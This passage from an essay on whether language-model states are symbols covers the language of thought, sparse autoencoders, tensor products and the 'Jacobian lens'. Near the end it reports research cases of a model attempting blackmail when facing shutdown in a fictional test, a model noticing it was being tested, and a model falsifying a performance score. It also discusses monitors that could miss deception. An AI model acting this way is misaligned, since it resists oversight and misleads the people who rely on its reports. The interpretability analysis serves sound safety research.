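The second premise is difficult for another reason. Written words and computer addresses most clearly share a role, since both recur in larger structures and give access to something. If that is all they share, symbols are defined by their function, like doorstops, rather than by an underlying nature, like gold, and the natural-kind account adds nothing to the functional-causal one. A very broad role also makes it unclear what the category could explain. Clancey raised this objection to Vera and Simon's notion of a symbol system, complaining that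 it put vending machines, cats and people together.

Nobody can test the third premise properly without knowing what the shared nature is. Experiments have found bound pairs, pointers and states that start procedures in language models, but these findings alone do not show that the models' representations are symbols. Breathing air was evidence that whales were mammals because, in other animals, it went together with warm blood and milk for a common reason. To use these findings in the same way, researchers have to identify which properties of symbols go together for a common reason.

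### Six properties of a language of thought

The most developed proposal comes from Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023). In *The best game in town*, they defend the hypothesis that much of the mind uses a language of thought (LoT), an internal code with some of the structure of a language. They list six properties of such a code and say that many of them, perhaps all, are not necessary. They do not claim outright that the code is a natural kind, but they write, "If LoT is a natural kind, then these properties should cluster together homeostatically". The kind in question is the whole format, and symbols would be its parts.

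| Property | What it requires | Evidence in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | separate parts for an object and for each of its features | edits can change one item and leave the others, but the items are added together in the vectors |
| Role-filler independence | the same *John* and the same role of agent, whoever fills it | shared patterns across roles in most tasks tested, though not clearly in arithmetic |
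| Predicate–argument structure | a predicate applied to an argument, within the internal state itself | moving *polite* from one noun to another changes how the model continues |
| Logical operators | the same *not*, *and*, *or* and *if*, whatever they apply to | success on logic problems, but no state identified as *not* |
| Inferential promiscuity | automatic use in inference, without relying on natural language | chains of variables followed within a single pass, in a small specialised network |
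| Abstract conceptual content | a category without specific sensory details, such as *bottle* with no particular shape | variables such as "same as the first item" that apply to unfamiliar items |

Whether the evidence supports discrete constituents and role-filler independence depends on an old dispute about whether a part must be physically present in the whole. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues say that tensor products only simulate compositionality, because they do not preserve the identity of the original parts. If so, the best evidence for structure in language models counts against these two properties. But their own description of role-filler independence requires only that an item keep its identity whichever role it fills. In the earlier example, the network can recover the same vector for *cats* whether *cats* is the subject or the object. Anyone who agrees with Fodor and McLaughlin that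 the part must be physically present will deny that recovering the vector is enough.

Experiments on people suggest another way to look for these properties. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues discuss object files, the representations people use to keep track of visible objects. A person may forget whether a book was open but remember its colour, which suggests that the two features are separate parts. People also sometimes attribute one object's colour to another, as if the colour had moved without changing. Language models make a similar mistake when they are asked for one person's favourite food and give the food in a neighbouring clause. The resemblance is suggestive, but the model stores the foods at separate positions in the text, so it may simply have retrieved the wrong one.

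A single unit that stands for a whole statement, such as *John smokes*, is not enough for predicate–argument structure. The edits to GPT-OSS are better evidence of this structure, since changing which noun an adjective modified left both words intact. But a pattern that attaches *polite* to *economists* might represent only the description *the polite economists*, not the statement that the economists are polite. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues look for the same difference in object files by asking whether a stored feature helps pick out the object or only adds information about it.

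Correct answers are not enough to show that a model represents logical operators. A model could learn that *not happy* goes with *sad* and *not open* with *closed* without a general way to represent negation. A stronger test would move a candidate state for *not* from a sentence about happiness into a sentence about doors. If the model then behaved as if the door were not open, and the same test worked for many other subjects, the state would be much like the operator that the proposal describes.

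The remaining two properties need some adaptation. A model trained only on text can't use its states independently of natural language as an animal can, but it can draw an inference in its activations without writing the steps down. It also has no sensory details to leave out. The nearest equivalent is to leave out the particular words, and the variables found in language models largely do this, though not completely.

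Quilty-Dunn and colleagues drew much of their evidence against neural networks from ones that classified or generated images, such as DALL-E 2, which in 2022 could not reliably distinguish a spoon in a cup from a cup on a spoon. They did not claim that there was anything networks could never do, and they allowed that a network might implement a language of thought.

### Whether the properties have one cause

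Even if a language model had all six properties, its states would not belong to a natural kind unless some mechanism made the properties occur together. McGrath, Russin and colleagues (2023), in *Properties of LoTs*, point out that some of them occur together by definition. Predicate–argument structure, for example, requires discrete constituents and role-filler independence. Suppose half of 100 systems have discrete constituents and half have role-filler independence, with no connection between the two. About 25 will have both, and only those 25 can have predicate–argument structure. Every system with predicate–argument structure will therefore have all three properties, even though no mechanism connects them. Evidence for a kind has to show that the properties occur together more often than chance and their definitions would produce.

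McGrath and colleagues also ask whether the properties are only signs of a language of thought, as footprints are signs of a bear, or are what it consists of. If they are only signs, a network could have all of them and still lack the mechanism that produces them in people. If they are what it consists of, any network with enough of them has a language of thought, and there is no further mechanism to find.

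In their reply to critics, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues admit that they do not know which account is right, but their working hypothesis is that the properties are signs of something deeper. They have considered that the properties might go together because they all make general reasoning more efficient, or because having them is what makes something a language. They also note that, for Boyd, properties can form a kind by making one another more likely, without an underlying mechanism.

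Whether networks belong to the kind depends on which of these explanations is correct. Unrelated fish can have fins of the same shape because vertebrates have only a few good ways to swim. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues suggest that some features of thought may have evolved repeatedly for similar reasons. If so, training could have produced the same cluster in networks. But if the human cluster depends on a particular brain mechanism, a network without that mechanism would be outside the kind, however closely it resembled the kind's members.

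Alternatively, language models might acquire each property separately from their training data. Text contains discrete words, grammatical roles, logical words and arguments, and a network could learn a separate mechanism for handling each.

The evidence so far does not favour a single mechanism. McCoy and colleagues found systematic bound pairs in GPT-2 XL, whereas Yang and colleagues found no robust evidence that GPT-2 models have the attention heads that turn particular words into variables. In a larger model, analogies between words relied partly on different heads from those used for abstract rules. The comparison is weak because these studies used different tasks and a cluster of properties can have exceptions. A better test would disable the parts of a network responsible for one property and measure the others. Neither role-filler independence nor abstract content requires the other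 by definition, so a common mechanism would be much more plausible if both became worse together while unrelated abilities survived.

The cluster may not exist even in people. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argues that discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators all fit human thought poorly. He points out that people find reasoning by rules much harder than they would if logical operators underlay most of their thinking. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that errors in such reasoning come from how people store and use beliefs, not from the format of the beliefs. If Lupyan is right, humans are not the clear examples of the cluster that the argument about networks needs.

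### How researchers use "representation"

Perhaps neither "symbol" nor "representation" names a natural kind. Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation*, notes that neuroscience has no widely accepted view of what makes neural activity a representation. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested how researchers apply the word "representation". They gave 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers short descriptions of experiments in which part of the brain responded to pictures of things such as faces and houses.

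The participants then rated six statements on a seven-point scale: that the brain activity represented the picture, was about it, identified it, carried information about it, responded to it or processed it. Favela and Machery varied whether the activity came from one neuron or a whole area, whether the area responded only to faces, and whether it contributed to a larger network. In a final study, an area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house, and the participants judged whether this was an error.

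Researchers from different disciplines gave similar answers. They preferred causal descriptions such as "responds to" and were unsure when to say that activity represented something. Favela and Machery suggest that scientists may need to reform the concept of representation or stop using it.

On Kripke and Putnam's view, the kind could exist despite this uncertainty. People used the word *gold* long before they could tell every piece of gold from an imitation, but they agreed on many samples, which chemists could study. A brain area that responds only to faces might seem a fairly clear sample of a representation, but many of the researchers would not commit themselves even about cases like this. The survey did not ask about symbols, and researchers might agree more about those because their definition is narrower.

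Richmond (2023), in a commentary, agrees that the answers show uncertainty. Ratings of statements about representation clustered in the middle of the scale, while ratings of causal statements clustered at the ends. But he argues that a scientific concept can be useful without sorting things into kinds. Engineers apply the mathematics of fluids to traffic without believing that traffic is a fluid. Similarly, calling an activation a symbol might lead a researcher to useful experiments, such as moving it from one structure to another, even if symbols are not a natural kind.

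### A machine on which the accounts disagree

Suppose scientists discover that human symbols depend on a general copying mechanism that can put any item into any role. This would explain why someone who learns the word *zork* can immediately say that zorks chase cats, that cats chase zorks, or that neither chases the other. Suppose also that this shared mechanism is what makes human symbols a natural kind.

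A hypothetical machine has three memory slots, for a subject, a verb and an object. Each slot holds a number that stands for a word, and 14 stands for *dogs* in either noun slot. With 50 nouns and 20 verbs, the machine can store any of 50 × 20 × 50 = 50,000 sentences. It can perform four tasks: identify who acts, identify who is acted on, exchange the two, and negate the sentence. It looks up each result in a table with 200,000 rows, one for every combination of sentence and task, and has no general rule for any of the tasks.

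The number 14 does everything its role requires. It recurs in different sentences, it lasts until something changes it, and replacing it with the number for *mice* changes every answer as it should. The machine's own processes read the slots, so a researcher does not need a contrived mapping to find the symbol. On a functional-causal account that requires only this role, 14 is a symbol for *dogs*. On the natural-kind account it is not, because the machine lacks the copying mechanism. Its answers are consistent only because whoever wrote the table made them so. Changing a single row could make its answer to one question about *dogs chase cats* wrong without affecting anything else.

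A supporter of the functional-causal account could object that the role should include accepting new words. Adding one noun to the machine creates 2,020 new sentences and requires 8,080 new rows, whereas a general rule would need no change. If symbols must be easy to extend in this way, the number 14 isn't a symbol on either account.

That answer does not work for every machine. A network could have all six properties and handle new words, but rely on several separate mechanisms to do so. Each state would pass every exchange test, but disabling the mechanism behind abstract content, for instance, would leave the other five properties intact. In people, by assumption, damage to the copying mechanism would weaken all six. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues allow for a network that is like a language of thought but might not belong to the same natural kind. Under a functional-causal account, its states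 would still be symbols, unless the role also covered how the system behaves after damage. The more such details the role includes, the less the two accounts differ.

Something can also be a symbol on a natural-kind account but not on a functional-causal one. A heart in a jar is still a heart, although it pumps nothing. When a transformer chooses its next word, the vectors from its last block at earlier positions have no effect on the choice. If one of them contained a bound pair that the network had built by the same mechanism that produces human symbols, the pair could be a symbol on a natural-kind account, but it would not be one on a functional-causal account because nothing in the network uses it.

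## What each account implies for interpreting language models

Most researchers who interpret language models want to know what a model will do, and few ask whether its states are symbols. The answer would still be useful if it helped them predict how a state will behave in cases they haven't tried.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a test case. The researchers found a direction for the word *France* in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. They gave the model unfinished sentences about France's capital, language and continent, and each time swapped this direction with the one for *China*. The model then named China's capital, language and continent.

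### Three readings of one direction

The direction for France could be a symbol because of its causal role, a symbol because it belongs to a natural kind, or a representation that is not a symbol. Each reading leads to different expectations.

| | Symbol by causal role | Member of a natural kind | Representation but not a symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | works wherever later computation uses it in the same way | works in unfamiliar tasks, because a general mechanism makes it available | works where it matters only whether France is relevant |
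| Other models | no prediction, so each model needs its own tests | the same cluster of properties in any model with the same mechanism | similar directions in models that learn from similar text |
| Recombination | can fill different roles, if the definition requires this | can fill any role, as can newly learned words | none, unless some other state records the roles |
| Errors | a wrong state produces a consistent set of wrong answers | damage to the mechanism weakens several properties together | mix-ups between similar countries, or about which country did what |

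The results on new tasks are mixed. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged directions for countries, months, animals and number words in 16 kinds of sentence. The expected answer became the model's top prediction in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange. The exchange worked best for countries and worst for number words, and most failures occurred where the original direction was weak. The direction for France therefore has a fairly general role, but the model may use other states to handle small numbers. *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* also reports a set of directions that a model reuses across contexts. Removing them made the model considerably worse at inferring answers from examples in the prompt.

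There is some evidence that different models develop similar structures. *What* in *What did the dog chase?* and *the cat* in *It was the cat that the dog chased* both stand for the thing chased, although they come near the start of the sentence. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) took the mechanism a model had learned for one such construction and tested it on another. They conclude that language models converge on similar abstract analyses. A natural-kind account would predict this, but the similarity could instead arise because the models learned from the same language.

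The sentences about France did not test recombination, because each mentioned only one country. They therefore leave open whether the direction is a symbol or only a representation.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

The search for such directions usually relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information linearly. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give one version of it:

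h = Σ c(i),

where h is the network's vector and each c(i) is the vector for one of the concepts it encodes. If *dogs* adds the same vector to every sentence about dogs, a probe can detect that vector and a researcher can add or remove it. Zhang and McCoy note growing evidence that networks don't encode every concept along a single direction, so the simplest form of the hypothesis is probably too strong.

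Even if a vector is a sum, it is hard to tell which parts were added, just as 10 could be 7 + 3 or 6 + 4. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to find the parts. It takes a vector from the language model and computes an activation for each of many features. It then multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds the results to reconstruct the original vector. Training favours accurate reconstructions in which most features have zero activation. For *dogs jump*, an ideal autoencoder would activate one feature for dogs and one for jumping. Researchers still have to work out what each feature stands for, for example by reading the texts that activate it most.

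Researchers were still using sparse autoencoders in 2026 and still disagreed about how well they work. Zhang and McCoy tested whether a feature was more active for sentences that contained its concept than for sentences that did not, which would happen half the time by chance. For ModernBERT, a model that turns text into vectors, a standard autoencoder reconstructed 98% of the variation in the vectors, but its features passed this test only 73% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct vectors accurately with features that do not match the concepts people would look for.

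### Why a list of features is not enough

Suppose an autoencoder works perfectly and has features for cats, dogs and chasing. It will list the same features for *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats*. Adding features for *subject* and *object* does not help, because both sentences have a subject and an object. The list also has to show which animal has which role.

Features for whole pairs, such as "cats as subject", would distinguish the sentences. But 50,000 words and 20 roles would require a million such features, and McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to have learned so many concepts. Tensor products avoid this problem by building every pair from shared parts.

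Zhang and McCoy argue that tensor products can also explain why several existing methods work. They fitted tensor products to the vectors of six models for sentences such as *the actor will see the chef*, using 77 occupations and five verbs. From these they derived four methods:

- **Analogies.** Replacing *chef* with *linguist* always adds the same vector, "linguist as object" minus "chef as object". The difference between two sentences can therefore be used to change a third.
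- **Linear probes.** A probe for the subject recovers the word bound to the subject role.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** Each feature detects one pair, such as "actor as subject".
- **Activation patching.** Copying an activation from a sentence with a different subject replaces one pair with another.

Zhang and McCoy then built working versions of these methods from the fitted products. Their probes were about as accurate as trained ones. For patching, they used prompts such as *the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the*, which a model should complete with *actor*. They calculated the difference between *actor* and *linguist* and added it to the activation, whereas ordinary patching would copy an activation from the same prompt about a linguist. The effects of the two methods had a correlation of more than 0.999 across layers and positions in three language models.

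This is weaker evidence for tensor products than it seems, because analogies and patching would work just as well if a model had a separate, unrelated vector for every role-filler pair. Only a test on withheld pairs can rule this out. Zhang and McCoy report that their products generalised to such pairs in an exploratory experiment. But they chose the roles themselves and used a single sentence pattern, so their results don't show how to recover binding from ordinary text.

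### From features to propositions

Knowing which concepts a model has combined may not reveal what it is trying to do. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should identify a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be true. In his example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active whether a system represents a command to kill people or a command not to. Even a complete proposition could be a goal, a belief or only a supposition.

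Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, in which a program would list an AI system's most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement that moving the queen to f8 will probably win, and then the goal of making that move.

Producing such a log would require not only detecting concepts but also determining what a negation applies to, because *the spy didn't say the door was open* differs from *the spy said the door wasn't open*. It would also require distinguishing attitudes by how the system uses a proposition. For example, a robot believes that the door is open if it uses *the door is open* to predict a draught, but has the proposition as a goal if it acts to make it true.

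Present methods can do only part of this. Researchers edited a language model so that its output located the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see it. But it did not complete *Rome has a tower called* with *the Eiffel Tower*. Chalmers concludes that the method does not seem to reveal a robust representation of the proposition.

Many probes also detect only one proposition each. Chalmers describes a 2024 method by Feng and colleagues that avoids this by using one probe for names, another for countries and a third for which names and countries belong together. With 100 names and 100 countries, researchers don't need a separate probe for each of the 10,000 possible statements about who lives where. Chalmers considers the method suggestive but far from open-ended.

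Symbol-like structure helps thought logging, because a program can read many propositions from a small set of reusable parts. But Chalmers does not require attitudes to consist of symbols. His broad notion of an attitude includes map-like states, and he thinks even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature and has a goal. A log could describe such a state in a sentence even if no parts of the state corresponded to the words.

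### States that a model could put into words

The direction for France came from a method that Gurnee and colleagues call the Jacobian lens. They calculated how a small change to a vector in a given layer would affect the vectors in the last layer, both at the same position and at later ones. They then averaged these effects over positions and 1,000 prompts to obtain a matrix J. For a vector h, the lens computes

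softmax(W · norm(J · h)),

where norm rescales the vector and W is the model's own matrix for turning vectors into scores for text tokens. The result is a ranking of the words that the vector tends to make the model say, immediately or later. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from the effect of one particular context. The calculation also gives a direction for each text token. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of states that combine a small number of these directions the J-space.

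The J-space often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed *The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is*, the lens showed *spider* in the middle layers. Swapping the direction for *spider* with the one for *ant* changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swaps like this worked on 70% of 50 similar prompts in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. They took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answers themselves, so the direction for *spider* was not simply representing the number 8.

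The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's vectors, but it strongly influences this kind of reasoning. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues identified the vector for an unspoken step without using the lens, then split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part gave the expected answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they also prevented the outside part from affecting the J-space, the success rate for swapping it fell to 6%.

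Many other abilities do not depend on the J-space. After the model read a passage in Spanish, replacing *Spanish* with *French* in the J-space made it report that the passage was in French and name Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. The model therefore had information about the language in more than one form, and the form it could report was not the one it used to continue the text.

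These results bear on the natural-kind account because several properties occurred together. The researchers chose the directions for their connection to words, but the directions also carried intermediate steps and could supply information for different tasks. When the researchers disabled the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that were best at copying these directions between positions, the rate at which the model reported an inserted concept fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling random heads did not reduce the rate. This suggests that the same mechanism spreads these states and makes them available for report. However, the experiments don't show that the directions combine into structures, so they are evidence for a kind made up of reportable states rather than symbols.

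Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens can show *spider*, *legs* and *eight* without showing how the model has connected them. If the directions for France and China are equally strong at the end of *France beat China*, exchanging their strengths would change nothing, so the strengths cannot record who won. If the winner's direction were always stronger, exchanging the strengths should reverse the model's answer about who won, which researchers could test.

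Each direction in the lens corresponds to a single text token, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. The researchers also cannot make sense of some of the lists of words. A well-practised computation may bypass the J-space, so a monitor based on the lens could miss harmful behaviour that had become automatic.

### Reading what a model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is much easier to read than their activations. But a model can reason about things it does not write down. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed *nine* and then *seven*, although the model wrote only the sentence.

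A model's written reasoning can also be part of how it reaches an answer. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed much of the J-space in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model did far better on school mathematics problems if it wrote out the steps than if it answered directly. They think it used the text to store results that it would otherwise have kept in the J-space.

A model's written explanation can consist of symbols without accurately describing what happened inside the model. For example, a model adding 36 and 47 might write *6 + 7 = 13, so carry the 1*. This could be a false description of its computation if it reached 83 through many narrow rules and learned the explanation from textbooks. An accurate report has to depend on the process it describes. If there is an internal state for the carried 1, researchers could change it and check whether both the answer and the explanation change. Editing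 the written step would instead test whether the model uses the text afterwards.

Sometimes the text a model writes does reflect an internal state that influences its behaviour. In one fictional scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had access to emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. In 71% of trials, the model wrote that the situation was a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words such as *fake* and *fictional*, that rate fell to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 trials. The model's representation of the situation as artificial therefore affected both its written reasoning and its actions.

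In other cases, the lens showed something that was not in the text. Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. The word *manipulation* appeared in the lens as the model typed the false figures. This is a useful warning sign, but one word is not enough to tell whether the model intended to manipulate someone, had noticed that its action was manipulative, or was only representing the topic.

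### Whether the label matters

Calling a state a symbol arguably makes no practical difference. Suppose two researchers know exactly when the direction for France is active, what it affects, how it combines with other states and when it fails. They will make the same predictions and edits even if only one of them calls it a symbol. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, connect such directions to conceptual understanding, and this connection does not depend on calling them symbols. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that symbols may describe the problems a network solves rather than its internal procedure, in which case engineers could explain the procedure without them.

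There is also a risk that the label will become too broad to be useful, as Yetman thinks "representation" already has in machine learning.

Researchers never know everything about a state, so what they call it can affect what they expect and which tests they run. Suppose a company finds a direction for deception and wants to use it to monitor a model. If the direction only represents the topic of deception, the monitor may also respond when the model reads a novel about a liar or decides not to deceive someone. The company would need another way to detect who is deceiving whom. If the direction is a symbol because of its causal role, it may help the company find the structures that represent who is deceiving whom, but the company would still have to test it in the next model. If the direction belongs to a natural kind, there is more reason to expect a counterpart in that model.

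The natural-kind label would save the most work if correct, but it has the least evidence. A company that relied on it without testing the next model could end up with a monitor that no longer detected deception. The functional-causal label is safer, as long as its users specify which role the internal state plays and in which tasks they have tested it.
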